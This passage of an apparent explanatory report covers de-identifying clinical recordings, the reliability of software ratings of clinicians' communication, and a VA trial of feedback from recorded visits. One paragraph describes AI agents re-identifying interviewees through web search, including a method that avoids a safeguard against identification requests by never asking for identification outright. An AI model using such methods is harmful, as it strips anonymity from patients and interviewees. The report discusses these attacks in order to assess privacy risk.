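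However, a person checks every recording before the project shares it, so patients should be better protected than the 91 percent figure suggests. The figure is mainly useful for estimating how much work the software saves.

The 97.5 percent rate is harder to interpret. If one word in 584 revealed something identifying, the simulated recordings contained about 120 such words, an average of three each. It is hard to see how 39 of 40 recordings could have passed unless most of those words were in a single recording or reviewers had fixed the audio before counting.

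### Small error rates over a whole conversation

Software that misses few identifiers can still leave at least one in many visits. Suppose a visit contains 20 identifiers and the software has a 98 percent chance of catching each one, independently of the others. The chance of catching all 20 is 0.98^20, or about 67 percent, which leaves about a 33 percent chance of missing at least one. At 99.5 percent per identifier, the chance of missing at least one falls to about 10 percent. Reducing it to 1 percent would require catching about 99.95 percent of identifiers.

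Real errors aren't independent, because a program that doesn't recognise an unusual surname will probably miss it every time the doctor says it. Fewer visits would then contain a leak than calculated, but the leaks would be worse. A missed date is also usually less revealing than a missed surname. Still, a patient told that the software is 98 percent accurate would probably not guess that a third of visits might contain a leak.

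### Language models that remove identifiers

Large language models can use context to recognise identifiers that older tools miss. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) compared eight language models with older tools on 100 children's cancer notes from Texas Children's Hospital. The best overall, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 96.0 percent of the identifiers that people had marked. TiDE, a tool from Stanford, found 75.9 percent, but it ran without the list of each patient's known identifiers that it normally uses. The gap was much smaller on a second set of 49 notes from the same hospital.

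The best model, at 96.0 percent, still missed 211 identifiers, or about two per note. Many were local terms, such as "TCH" for Texas Children's, which hospital staff would recognize but a general instruction to remove HIPAA identifiers doesn't explain. When the researchers told the model to look for the hospital's abbreviations, building names and pager numbers, the number of local identifiers it missed fell from 61 to 13, but the model also removed more harmless text.

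The models also removed 414 items that the human annotators hadn't marked as identifiers. An expert reviewed 49 of these in context and judged them all to be genuine identifiers. The 49 came from the notes where the models and the annotators disagreed most, so the rest may include some items that aren't identifiers. Even so, published accuracy rates usually measure the share of human-marked identifiers that a model removes, which leaves out any that the annotators missed.

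A tool that works at one hospital can fail at another. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a trained model that found only 39 percent of the names in a set of nursing notes, where dictionary-based tools found 97 percent. According to the paper, the strongest language models run on outside companies' servers, and hospital policies and data agreements often forbid sending notes there. A clinic could have to share identifiable transcripts with another company to de-identify them. Texas Children's used a contract under which the service kept none of the text.

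Nearly all of this testing used written notes. *RedactOR*, by Singh, Dzialo and colleagues, proposes a fully automated system that also handles clinical audio, without the final human check that Penn uses. Because speech recognition gets many words wrong, a clinic would be unwise to assume that software will be as accurate on conversations as on notes. It could test this by having two people mark the identifiers in a sample of its own recordings and comparing their marks with what the software removed.

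### Working out who the patient was

Removing every listed identifier still leaves other clues to a patient's identity. Palacios and colleagues cite an example from Washington State, where hospital discharge records omitted patients' names and addresses but gave the hospital, the diagnosis and the attending physician. News reports were enough to match 35 of 81 named patients to their records. Keeping the doctor's name in a dataset can therefore also make patients easier to identify.

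Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, tested whether patients could be re-identified from 222,949 NYU Langone notes. They removed the identifiers with Philter, the program in Penn's pipeline, and trained a small language model to guess six facts from what remained: the patient's sex, borough, type of insurance and whether the area was rich or poor, plus the month and year of the note. They then searched the hospital's database for patients who matched the guesses and picked one at random.

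The attack's chance of success is the chance that the matching group contains the right patient, divided by the number of people in the group. If the group contained the patient half the time and had 200 members, the attack would succeed in 0.25 percent of cases. In the study, the highest success rate was 0.34 percent, or about one in 300. Guessing the most common value for each fact succeeded at most 0.0091 percent of the time.

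One in 300 is a low risk for an ordinary patient with headaches, and the attack required the hospital's complete patient database, which few outsiders can access. It also required a large set of notes for which the researchers already knew the answers. Other features of the test made the risk look lower. The language model was small and old by 2026 standards, and the test chose randomly from the final group of patients, whereas a real attacker could search social media for the most likely person. A patient with a rare disease would also be easier to find than the average patient.

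Jiang and colleagues apply the 0.34 percent rate to 278 million urban Americans and conclude that accepting it would expose more than 800,000 people. This extrapolation works only if the attacker already knows which hospital each patient used. An attacker searching the whole country would find far more people who match each record, and would be much less likely to pick the right one.

Their more troubling result is that some of the clues come from the diagnosis itself. They measured how well a model could predict a patient's borough, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. It scored 82.8 with the full note and 78.4 after de-identification, so removing the identifiers made little difference. With the diagnosis alone it scored only 58.6, but a researcher can hardly remove the diagnosis from a medical dataset.

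Conversations probably contain more clues to a patient's identity than notes do, because people describe their lives in them. The closest tests used non-medical interviews. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), the researcher took 125 anonymised interviews with scientists, selected the 24 that mentioned a publication and used AI to match six of them to a specific paper. *AgentDoxx* (2026) covers 1,250 interviews from the same collection, most of them with people who weren't scientists. An AI model with web search named a candidate with high confidence in 124 cases on the first pass, but these identifications were not confirmed.

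*AgentDoxx* also describes an attack in which the attacker never asks the model to identify anyone. The model works out what public records someone in the interviewee's occupation would have, lists the relevant details from the interview and searches for matching work. A safeguard that blocks requests to identify people could easily miss this attack.

Scientists are unusually easy to identify because they publish detailed accounts of their work. The woman with headaches has probably published nothing about her condition. But some patients write about their illnesses online or raise money for treatment, and a transcript that repeats the same story could lead back to them. These tests don't show how often someone could identify a patient this way, and the interview percentages are not estimates for clinic visits.

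### Disguising a voice

Mopidevi and colleagues relied on reviewers to judge whether the altered voices were safe. They didn't test whether speaker recognition software could match an altered voice to a recording of the same person. Such a test would give the software pairs of recordings and measure how often it correctly judged whether both came from the same speaker. If it did no better than guessing, the disguise would have worked against that software.

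A reviewer who has never met the doctor can't recognise her voice, so a manual check is weak evidence that the voices are unidentifiable. It is better evidence that names have been removed, because a careful listener can hear any that remain. Penn's method also leaves the speed of speech unchanged, so someone who knows the doctor might recognise her rhythm and favourite phrases.

Doctors are probably at more risk than patients of being identified by voice. Many have given recorded lectures or interviews, which an attacker could use for comparison, and colleagues hear their voices every day. Vendors may also hold voice data, as Microsoft does when it keeps its users' voice patterns. A convincing test would therefore include recordings of the same doctors from other settings and train the identification software on voices altered in the same way.

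### What communication feedback needs

The voice change made some speakers sound robotic or childlike, and Mopidevi and colleagues acknowledge that it can remove emotional cues that clinicians and researchers want to study. For example, "I'm sorry to hear that" can be kind or perfunctory, depending on how the doctor says it. Blurring the whole picture similarly hides facial expressions, so a reviewer can still see the doctor lean towards the patient but not whether she looks concerned.

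Removing life details can also hide a doctor's failure to respond to a patient's concern. If the software deletes everything about the brother, the transcript shows a doctor moving efficiently from headaches to blood pressure. A reviewer couldn't tell that the doctor had passed over a serious worry, which may be the most useful thing the doctor could learn from the visit.

Changing details may work better than deleting them. *TIDE 2.0* (2026) describes a tool that replaces identifiers in notes with realistic substitutes and shifts the dates. Its developers don't claim the result meets Safe Harbor, and warn that combinations of age, date and location can still identify someone. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) describes a more extensive method for interviews, in which an AI attacker looks for details that could identify the speaker and a language model then rewrites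 them. In the headache visit, the brother who lost his job might become a cousin whose business was failing. A reviewer could still judge the doctor's response, but the transcript would no longer be an accurate record of the visit, so it would be unsuitable for settling a complaint. The de-identified case slides used for veterans' clinics are also better suited to teaching than to checking what was said.

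The simplest conversation measures can be useful while revealing almost nothing about the patient. For example, a clinic can note that the doctor did 61 percent of the talking and then delete the recording. Jiang and colleagues quote Ohm's claim that data can be "either useful or perfectly anonymous but never both", which is too pessimistic for measures like this. But a reviewer who wants to judge whether the doctor was kind will need some of the material that identifies people.

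When researchers or teachers need that material, restricting who sees it may protect patients better than removing more of it. Penn plans to have researchers apply for access to Observer. Jiang and colleagues recommend stricter controls for riskier data, and want patients to know that de-identification reduces the risk but doesn't guarantee anonymity. A doctor asking for permission could say, "We'll remove your name and other details, but someone might still work out who you are." Some patients would refuse after hearing that, but it is more accurate than promising anonymity.

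De-identification protects clinicians less than patients, because feedback has to reach the right clinician. A clinic could replace each doctor's name with a code and give the key to someone who has no say over pay or discipline. Reviewers could then score visits without knowing whose they were, and the doctor could still get her results. If her manager also has the key, the code hides her name only from outsiders.

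## How accurately software can score a clinician over time

When researchers tried their software on 108 new primary care visits, its ratings of doctors' warmth were slightly less accurate than a coin toss. Its ratings of dominance were a little better. Measures such as talking time are easier to get right because they don't require interpreting tone of voice. Recording hundreds of visits per doctor makes all of these scores steadier, but not necessarily accurate.

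### What the software computes

Once diarization has labelled who spoke when, software can add up each person's talking time, count turns and measure the gaps between them. In *ConverSense*, Bedmutha, Tsedenbal and colleagues (2024) describe a feedback tool that treats a gap between turns as a pause and any overlap as an interruption. They acknowledge that real interruptions are more complicated. Under their rule, a patient who murmurs "mm-hm" while the doctor explains a test counts as interrupting, as does a doctor who says "yes, go on" while the patient is talking.

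Even talking time has more than one definition. *CommSense* (Wang, Hassan and colleagues, 2024) describes a smartwatch system that flags clinicians who speak for more than half of the whole conversation. The doctor in the headache visit did 61 percent of the talking, but she spoke for 330 of the visit's 600 seconds, or 55 percent. Both figures are correct, so if her clinic switched from a product that used the first measure to one that used the second, she could appear to have improved by six points without talking any less.

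There is some reason to measure how much room patients get to talk. Dartmouth's *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Doctors and Patients Have Better Conversations?* reports that giving patients this room is correlated with their taking their medicines and remembering information, but that doesn't prove that a doctor who talks less will have healthier patients.

Other measures need a transcript. Wang and colleagues trained a language model on 80,496 health-related questions from Amazon to detect open-ended questions. They detect jargon by checking the clinician's words against a Harvard medical dictionary, excluding common terms such as "vein". They count more than 15 words per sentence as unclear. "I think we should check your blood pressure again in two weeks, just to be safe" has 16 words and would fail, though few patients would struggle with it.

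Their rules for emotion are cruder. One rule gives credit when the emotional tone of the two speakers' words matches. A doctor who tells a frightened patient that the scan is clear could lose credit for using cheerful words. Another rule checks for a ten-second pause after bad news.

ConverSense bases its ratings of dominance and warmth on 178 measurements of each three-minute slice of a visit. Of these, 26 describe turns, pauses and interruptions, and 152 describe sound, such as pitch and loudness. A statistical model learns which combinations go with high ratings from trained human coders. The model does not use the words spoken, so a doctor who cheerfully ignored a patient's mention of a brother's drinking could still be rated as warm. The researchers left out empathy because they found no research linking it to vocal behaviour in clinical visits.

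Large language models can rate empathy from a transcript by following a written scoring guide. They could detect, for example, that a doctor never responded to a patient's news about a brother, but they can't assess the doctor's tone of voice from a transcript alone.

### Tests on real primary care visits

In *Artificial intelligence-generated feedback on social signals in patient-provider communication*, Bedmutha, Bascom and colleagues (2024) report one of the few tests on real visits that also tried the software on new patients. They cut audio of 145 primary care visits, taken from a 2002–2006 study, into 690 three-minute slices. Three trained coders rated each slice from 1 to 6, with 3 as average, on qualities such as dominance, warmth and engagement. Projects in US veterans' clinics also rely on human coding, but it can take hours per visit, so there is a clear case for automating it.

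The coders rated doctors' warmth as average in 450 slices, high in 236 and low in only four. With so few low ratings, the researchers dropped that category and trained the software to tell high from average. At best, it can therefore recognise unusually warm doctors, but not the cold ones an employer would presumably most want to find.

The models beat a simple baseline on seven measures in the original recordings, but that baseline was probably easy to beat. The published figures imply that it always guessed "average", even for qualities that the coders had mostly rated high. For doctors' dominance, the best model scored 0.516 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives both categories equal weight, compared with about 0.49 for a coin toss.

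The researchers then recorded the 108 new visits, with 15 clinicians at four clinics in Washington and California. They report balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the share of high slices and the share of average slices that the software classified correctly. Guessing would score 0.5. The software scored highest on doctors' dominance (0.577) and lowest on doctors' warmth (0.448), with the other five measures between 0.496 and 0.517. Bedmutha and colleagues conclude that three of the models show potential to generalise, but only the dominance model did noticeably better than guessing, and its margin was small.

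All seven models also passed a fairness test, which compares how often the software predicts a high rating for visits by white patients and by other patients. But a coin toss would pass this test too, since it gives every visit the same chance of a high rating. A more useful test would compare how often the software is wrong for each group.

The project also asked 24 primary care clinicians to help design the feedback. Their input is evidence of what clinicians might use, but not of whether the scores are right. Fifteen thought raw counts were not enough without context. "Not all interruptions are bad," one said, explaining that a visit lasts 15 minutes and a doctor sometimes gets the information by interrupting.

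### Scripts, actors and therapy transcripts

CommSense's results look much better, but they come from simulated conversations. Its 40 participants (35 nursing and medical students and five practising clinicians) read aloud from eight scripts while members of the research team played the patients. The researchers marked in advance which passages showed good or bad communication, then checked whether the software found them. In the "good" scripts, balanced accuracy was 0.86 for presence (pauses, listening and not dominating the conversation), 0.76 for open-ended questions and 0.66 for empathy.

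Scripts made the task easier in some ways, since many people were reading the same lines. But more than half of the participants failed to interrupt when the script called for it, so the software was marked down for missing interruptions that never happened.

Newer language models agree with human raters fairly well when actors play the patients. In *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026), GPT-5.4 reached an intraclass correlation of 0.746 with the human consensus, using a version of the measure that also falls when scores are consistently too high or too low. The researchers chose GPT-5.4 from several candidates using the same ratings, which probably inflates its result slightly. The best correlation any candidate reached was 0.598 for explicit communication and 0.698 for empathy.

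*Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment*, another simulation study, found broadly similar patterns in the scores given by an AI evaluator and 16 human raters. They scored 20 sessions, ten for each of two kinds of therapy, which is too few to show whether the evaluator could rank therapists.

Agreement is lower with real clients. *Artificial Authority*, a review of language models as judges in healthcare, describes a study by Li and colleagues of 859 text-based therapy sessions between nine counsellors and 82 clients. Scores from the best set-up, GPT-4 with detailed scoring guidelines and instructions to extract its evidence, had a correlation of about 0.50 with human experts' scores. Because the sessions were typed, there were no transcription errors to affect the model's scores.

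| Study | Conversations | Compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedmutha and colleagues | Real: 108 new primary care visits | Trained coders | Balanced accuracy 0.45 to 0.58 |
| Wang and colleagues | Simulated: 40 people reading scripts | Passages marked in advance | Balanced accuracy 0.66 to 0.86 in "good" scripts |
| *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* | Simulated: actors as patients | Consensus of human raters | Intraclass correlation 0.75 |
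| Li and colleagues, in *Artificial Authority* | Real: 859 typed therapy sessions | Human experts | Correlation about 0.50 |

The rows use different statistics, so 0.58 in one can't be set directly against 0.50 in another.

*Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Supervision and Training of Psychologists* (Da Silva, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) reviews 73 sources and cites similar figures, including a correlation of 0.60 for empathy. It cautions that agreeing with human raters doesn't make software equivalent to a supervisor. The software may still be good enough for research. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to rate 1,573 therapy sessions and study how therapists' behaviour relates to what clients disclose. Random errors in the ratings matter less for finding a pattern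 across that many sessions than for judging one therapist.

### How good the human raters are

Human ratings are themselves an imperfect standard for judging software. *Rating Communication in GP Consultations* had four trained raters score each of 56 filmed British consultations, and the average of their scores had a reliability of 0.77. The published variances (1.01 between consultations and 1.18 between raters of the same consultation) imply a reliability of only 0.46 for a single rater (1.01/2.19). Even software that judged every consultation perfectly would correlate only about 0.68 with one rater (the square root of 0.46). Some of the disagreement in the tests above is therefore probably due to error in the human ratings.

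Patients in the same study rated the consultations much higher than the trained raters did. The patients' median score was 91 out of 100, and they gave 21 of the 56 consultations a perfect 100, while the raters' median was 4.3 out of 10. A tool trained on the raters' scores could rate a doctor's communication as poor in a visit that her patient thought was excellent. A clinic should decide whose scores it wants software to reproduce before asking how accurately the software reproduces them.

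### Why one visit says little

*Learning in the workplace*, an observation and interview study, found that physicians changed how they communicated both within and between visits, often without noticing. One described the strategy as "responding to what the patient gives you back". A doctor may do most of the talking when explaining a new diabetes diagnosis and very little when a patient is grieving. A score based on only one of those visits would mostly reflect the reason for the appointment.

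Averaging over visits helps, and the Spearman-Brown formula estimates by how much:

R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the reliability of a score from one visit, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between doctors. The number n is how many visits are scored, and R is the reliability of their average score. If r is 0.15, then 23 visits give R = (23 × 0.15) / (1 + 22 × 0.15) = 3.45/4.30, or 0.80. The formula assumes that the visits are comparable and their errors independent. Five visits from one talkative patient don't have independent errors, so they give a clinic less information about the doctor than visits from five different patients.

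The nearest measured values come from patients' ratings of doctors and are lower than 0.15. Roberts, Campbell and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding high and low patient experience scores in primary care*, collected 7,721 questionnaires about 105 English GPs. Differences between doctors accounted for 6.4 percent of the variation in communication scores, and differences between practices for 1.8 percent. Nearly all the rest was variation among patients of the same doctor. A doctor needed 27 ratings for a reliability of 0.7 and 46 for 0.8. Applying the formula in reverse gives a reliability of about 0.08 for one rating.

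Other studies of patients' ratings give similar results. *Variance components of ratings of physician-patient communication* (Röttele, Schlett and colleagues, 2021) also reports 0.08, for German back pain patients' ratings of satisfaction and open communication. *How many patients are required to provide a high level of reliability*, a Japanese study of an empathy questionnaire, found that 38 ratings per doctor were enough for a reliability of 0.8, which implies about 0.10 for a single rating. Software might be more reliable because it applies the same standard every day, whereas patients are more generous on some days than others. It might be less reliable if talking time depends mainly on why the patient came. A clinic could estimate r for its own software by comparing the spread between doctors' averages with the spread among each doctor's visits.

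A clinic with AI scribes can easily collect enough visits. A doctor who sees 28 patients a week and uses the scribe for 59 percent of them, the average at UCSF, records 46 visits in about three weeks.

Even a reliability of 0.8 leaves many mistakes. If a hospital with 100 doctors singles out the ten with the lowest average scores, and scores follow a bell curve, about three of those ten don't belong in the bottom ten. If the hospital used only one visit per doctor, with r at 0.15, about seven wouldn't belong there.

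Tracking one doctor's progress is harder still, because both the earlier and later averages contain error. With R at 0.8 in each period, a doctor who started out average would have to end up ahead of roughly nine in ten of her colleagues before the change could be distinguished from chance at the usual 95 percent level. A smaller improvement could be real but indistinguishable from the effect of an easier run of patients. Longer periods make smaller changes detectable, but they also mix the doctor's old habits with her new ones.

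### Errors that more visits don't remove

The formula counts anything consistent about a doctor's scores as a real difference. Suppose the microphone in one exam room picks up sound from the doctor's chair more strongly, which adds six points to her measured share of the talking at every visit. After 300 visits, with r at 0.15, her average would have a reliability of 0.98 but would still be six points too high.

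Accents can have the same effect. If speech recognition mistranscribes the English of a doctor's Vietnamese-speaking patients, it may also miss her open questions about what they said. She would lose a little credit in each of those visits, and a colleague with few such patients would rarely lose any. Bedmutha, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SocialLM*, used language models to track 20 behaviours in transcripts of real visits and found that accuracy varied with the patient's race and the part of the visit. To reduce the variation, they propose combining several models, weighted by how well they agree for each group.

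Interpreters could produce much larger errors. Suppose the woman with headaches had needed an interpreter, who repeated everything she and the doctor said and so spoke for 540 seconds, as long as the two of them combined. Software that recognises only a doctor and a patient would have to count the interpreter's speech as theirs. The doctor's share of the talking would fall from 61 to 31 percent if that speech were all counted as the patient's, and rise to 81 percent if it were all counted as the doctor's. A clinic could avoid this by leaving out interpreted visits, but then its scores would not reflect how the doctor treats patients who need interpreters.

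In some families and cultures, people talk over each other to show interest, while in others a long silence is polite. A tool that counts every overlap as an interruption will give lower scores to doctors who have many patients from the first group, even when they get on well with those patients.

Scores can be partly corrected for case mix, meaning the kinds of patients and problems a doctor sees. When Roberts and colleagues adjusted for patients' age, sex, ethnicity and health, the number of ratings needed to reach 0.8 rose from 36 to 46. This suggests that some of the apparent difference between doctors was a difference between their patients. No such adjustment covers everything. A model that includes only patients' age and health makes no allowance for a GP who takes on the practice's angriest patients.

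Missing visits are harder to correct for, because nobody knows what the scores would have been. In *Rating Communication in GP Consultations*, 71.4 percent of eligible patients agreed to take part, and those who declined commonly gave reasons related to their medical problem. A doctor who is best at conversations about miscarriage or addiction may have few of them recorded. Doctors also choose when to switch the scribe on, and if scores affected their pay, some would surely leave it off when they expected an argument.

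A software update could change a clinician's scores even if their behaviour stayed the same. In Li and colleagues' study, giving the models more detailed scoring guidelines raised their average correlation with human ratings by about 24 percent, so a vendor could shift every doctor's scores just by rewriting the instructions. Replacing the underlying model could do the same. If an update in June added 0.3 to all empathy ratings, comparisons between colleagues in July would be unaffected, but a doctor's record from January to December would show a false improvement. Nobody appears to have published a study of how much such updates change clinicians' scores.

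Running the old and new versions of the software on the same recordings would show how an update changes the scores, but many clinics and vendors soon delete their recordings. A clinic could instead keep a small permanent set of recorded visits with actors and rescore it after every update. This would reveal a general shift in scores, but might miss one that affected only certain accents or kinds of visit. The vendor would also have to tell the clinic whenever it changed the software.

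### How accurate is accurate enough

If only the doctor sees the result, she can compare it with her own memory of the visit, and a mistake may waste no more than a minute of her time. CommSense's precision for empathy was 0.68, so about a third of the passages it labelled empathic were not ones the researchers had marked. That error rate is tolerable for a prompt such as "You may have interrupted here. Was there more she wanted to say?" Measures of talking time and open questions are probably ready for this kind of formative use, if a clinic first checks them on its own recordings. A warmth rating that does worse than chance is not ready, because a conscientious doctor might change a good manner to raise her score.

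The display should be no more precise than the measurement. ConverSense converts its categories back to a six-point scale, counting average as 3 and high as 5, and shows the doctor an average for the visit. A doctor who sees 3.8 might reasonably think the software can detect the difference between a 3.6 and a 3.8 in her manner, when it has only sorted slices of the visit into average and high.

Several clinicians in the design project wanted clips of the visit next to their scores, which would let them check the scores themselves. Clips would also help with written comments. In *Ambient AI Scribes to Create Educational Feedback Notes for Medical Students*, Talwalkar, Chartash and colleagues (2026) had AI summarise instructors' spoken feedback after practice interviews with actors. Of 117 points checked, the AI misrepresented eight and invented two. When the instructors edited the summaries,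 they corrected seven of the eight misrepresented points but left in both invented ones. Linking each comment to the moment it describes would make invented comments easier to spot, although the clinic would have to keep the audio until the doctor had checked them.

A decision about pay or dismissal needs much stronger evidence, apart from any legal limits on software that infers emotion. Roberts and colleagues cite 0.8 as the desirable minimum reliability for moderate to high stakes. At that level, about three of the doctors in a bottom ten would still not belong there, so 0.9 seems a more reasonable minimum for ending someone's employment. Reaching 0.9 takes 51 visits if r is 0.15, or 104 if r is 0.08. The employer would also have to show that the score agrees with several trained raters on real visits from its own clinics, and that its errors are no worse for doctors whose patients have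 strong accents or need interpreters. It would need to use the same version of the software for the whole period, or rescore the earlier visits with the new version.

Before anyone acts on the software's score, trained people who don't know the doctor should listen to a sample of visits. A manager's impression can't replace this review. *Workplace-based assessment of communication skills*, a small pilot with medical students, found that ratings by the students' physician mentors correlated only weakly with those of impartial raters.

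No tool described here has met that standard, and the one tested on new primary care visits performed close to chance on six of its seven measures. An employer who used such scores to award bonuses today would be awarding them almost at random, and the doctors who lost out would find that much harder to detect than if the employer had openly drawn lots.

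## Trials of giving clinicians feedback from recorded visits

In the main field test of feedback from recorded visits, patients at six US Department of Veterans Affairs medical centres recorded 4,496 visits with 666 clinicians from May 2017 to May 2019. Trained people, not AI, scored the recordings, and the clinicians then discussed the results. Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) report in *Evaluation of a Patient-Collected Audio Audit and Feedback Quality Improvement Program* that clinicians took account of patients' circumstances 72 percent of the time after getting feedback, up from 67 percent. The share of their patients who went into hospital fell from 19.0 to 16.5 percent. The programme cost $337,242, or about $75 a recording, and reportedly saved $25.2 million. The evidence that clinicians changed their behaviour is fairly convincing, but the evidence for the savings is much less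 convincing.

### Four questions about each visit

The VA coders listened for contextual errors, rather than measuring warmth or talking time. A doctor makes a contextual error by choosing a treatment that would suit most people but not this patient's circumstances, such as more insulin for someone who can't afford the current dose. The medical record usually doesn't show these errors, because a doctor who never asked about money will write only that she raised the dose.

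Coders could also see the patient's chart, and they asked four questions about each visit. Was there a "red flag" (a sign that the patient was struggling, such as missed appointments)? Did the clinician ask about it? Did a relevant circumstance become known, whether or not the clinician had asked? Did the plan of care address it?

In one visit, a diabetic patient's HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, had risen from 7.2 to 9.1. The physician asked why and learned that thieves had twice taken the patient's medicines from the apartment entryway. The physician had the medicines sent to the hospital pharmacy instead, and four months later the patient's HbA1c was 7.4.

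Another patient's HbA1c had risen from 6.8 to 8.3, and the clinician didn't ask why. The patient happened to mention giving up basketball because of a knee injury. The clinician examined the knee and prescribed pain medicine, but didn't discuss how to exercise without straining it. The coders counted this as a contextual error, and five months later the patient's HbA1c was 8.7.

The second verdict is debatable, since treating the pain might have been the quickest way to get the patient back on the court. In earlier testing, trained coders agreed 85 percent of the time on whether a plan was a contextual error. Two coders who each passed 70 percent of plans at random would agree 58 percent of the time, so 85 percent is respectable but leaves some verdicts open to dispute. Still, the method distinguished between two visits that a simpler measure, such as a software count of interruptions, could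 easily have scored the same.

### Six sites, starting at different times

The researchers used a stepped-wedge design, in which every site gets the intervention but they start at different times. They could then compare each site with its own earlier results and with sites that had not yet started.

Four of the six sites were new to the programme. For the first seven months, coders scored visits there but gave the clinicians no feedback. Two of these sites then began standard feedback, which consisted of roughly monthly discussions of anonymised cases, a chart of the group's performance and a weekly case by email. Six months later, those two moved to enhanced feedback and the other two began standard feedback. Enhanced feedback included nurses and pharmacists, showed what had later happened to each patient, and offered physicians credit towards renewing their board certification.

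| Site | Recordings before feedback | With standard feedback | With enhanced feedback | Timing of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1,187 | Already under way |
| B | 100 | 291 | 320 | Fixed in advance |
| C | 303 | 200 | 376 | Random, early pair |
| D | 86 | 70 | 323 | Random, early pair |
| E | 306 | 177 | 286 | Random, late pair |
| F | 287 | 80 | 104 | Random, late pair |

Randomisation decided only which two of the four new sites went first. There are six ways to pick two sites from four, so chance differences between the hospitals could easily have affected the result. Site A is a bigger problem because it supplied 46 percent of the recordings made under enhanced feedback and none of those made without feedback. The raw figures of 67 and 72 percent therefore come from different mixtures of hospitals. Weiner and colleagues adjusted for site, which helps, but there is still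 no before-and-after comparison for site A.

### How much clinicians changed

Clinicians dealt with 413 of the 618 circumstances that came up before feedback (67 percent) and 1,707 of 2,367 afterwards. After adjustment for site and time, the odds of dealing with one were 1.3 times as high after feedback (95 percent confidence interval 1.1 to 1.6). Starting from 67 percent, that would mean an improvement of 2 to 10 percentage points. The researchers had planned the study around the effects seen in earlier work, such as a rise from 45 to 65 percent, so the result was disappointing by their own standard, though still useful.

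Clinicians also became more likely to ask about red flags, but over the whole study they asked about only 55 percent of them. Patients volunteered another 821 relevant circumstances, more than a quarter of all those the coders found.

The coding team also prepared the feedback slides, so its members presumably knew which sites were getting feedback, and some may have scored those visits a little more generously. The researchers guarded against such bias more carefully when measuring outcomes. Four to six months after each visit, a coder checked the patient's chart without knowing whether the original plan had passed.

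By then, the red flag had improved in 73 percent of cases where the clinician had dealt with the patient's circumstances, compared with 46 percent where the clinician hadn't. However, the study didn't randomly assign patients to good or bad plans, and some problems are easier to fix than others. A doctor can redirect deliveries of medicines that are being stolen in a minute, but can't do much about a patient's loneliness. Outcomes were also available for only 57 percent of the circumstances. The gap therefore probably overstates the effect of a better plan, although an earlier study with VA trainee doctors found a very similar gap (71 against 46 percent).

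### Whether feedback prevented hospital stays

An improvement of five points could hardly explain the whole fall in hospital stays. Coders found about 66 relevant circumstances per 100 visits, so clinicians would have dealt with three or four more of them than before. Even if dealing with a circumstance raised the chance of improvement from 46 to 73 percent, only about one more red flag per 100 visits would have improved. If patients see their doctor four times a year, that is about four a year per 100 patients. The hospitalisation rate fell by 2.5 per 100, so more than half of those improvements would have had to keep someone out of hospital, yet many were as minor as a refilled prescription or a kept appointment.

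The claim is easier to believe after adjusting for differences between patients, which shrinks the fall in hospital stays from 13 percent of the baseline rate to about 7 percent, or 1.3 patients per 100. Clinicians may also have improved in ways the coders didn't score. Even so, about a third of the extra improvements would have had to prevent a hospital stay.

Emergency visits didn't change, which makes it harder to accept that better care was preventing crises. Many unplanned hospital stays begin in an emergency department, so preventing crises should have reduced emergency visits too. Patients might have arrived as often as before but less ill. Hospitals might also have become less inclined to admit people, or more veterans might have gone to hospitals outside the VA, whose admissions the VA's data might not fully capture.

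Weiner and colleagues controlled for time when analysing clinicians' behaviour. For hospital stays, they list adjustments for site and for patients' sex, race, age and health risk, but not for time. In a stepped-wedge study, the feedback always comes after the baseline, so if VA hospitals were admitting fewer people each year anyway, the programme could appear to have caused the fall.

The savings estimate is also far too precise. Its confidence interval runs from $23.9 million to $26.6 million, but the interval for the fall in hospital stays runs from 2 to 12 percent. If the true fall was 2 percent, the savings would be less than a third of the published figure. The estimate covers all the clinicians' patients, most of whom never recorded a visit. That is reasonable if clinicians changed their habits with everyone, but it means other causes could explain more of the estimated savings.

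The programme may still have been good value. Its estimate of 987 avoided hospital stays implies a saving of about $25,500 per stay. At that rate, preventing 14 stays would have covered the programme's cost.

### What patients and clinicians could refuse

Staff and trained volunteers recruited patients from a table in the waiting room. Those who agreed signed a consent form and carried an encrypted recorder into the visit. They could switch it off at any time. Only the coding team could open the recordings, and it removed identifying details before showing cases to anyone else.

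The programme also tried to make the feedback feel safe for clinicians. A respected colleague, usually a primary care physician, led the discussions at already scheduled meetings. Clinicians received their own results only if they asked. Nobody was supposed to use the results for discipline, and clinicians who ignored the feedback faced no consequences.

Most clinicians couldn't opt out of being recorded. The VA classed the programme as quality improvement, so five of the six sites enrolled nearly all clinicians. At site B, clinicians had to opt in and patients had to show the recorder. Patients at the other sites could hide it, so a clinician there could be recorded without having agreed and without knowing which patient was recording. A private clinic in a state that requires all-party consent, such as California, would need its doctors' consent before copying this approach.

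A doctor can agree to hidden recording in advance, though. *Covert audio recording of the clinical encounter to identify learning needs* describes a version of the VA method for trainee paediatricians in Chicago. The trainees gave written consent, and the project then encouraged parents to keep the recorder hidden. This respects the doctor's choice, and she is less likely to change her behaviour if she doesn't know which visits are recorded. However, the doctors who most need feedback may be the least likely to volunteer.

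### The complaint to Congress

The VA's work on recorded visits drew complaints before the main evaluation began. In June 2015, subcommittee chairman Mike Coffman wrote to the VA to ask how it had approved the project (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, 2015). He objected that actors with hidden microphones had taken appointments needed by real veterans. He also passed on complaints made to the local union that staff had approached one veteran at least four times, that some feared the VA would "flag" them as uncooperative if they refused, and that no veteran had signed a consent form.

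The letter conflates two projects. The actors were part of a 2007 to 2009 research study that ethics boards had approved and the physicians had consented to. The study did use real appointment slots, so that complaint had some basis. The physicians planned error-free care in 73 percent of straightforward visits but only 22 percent of visits where something in the patient's life, such as being unable to afford medicine, changed what care was appropriate.

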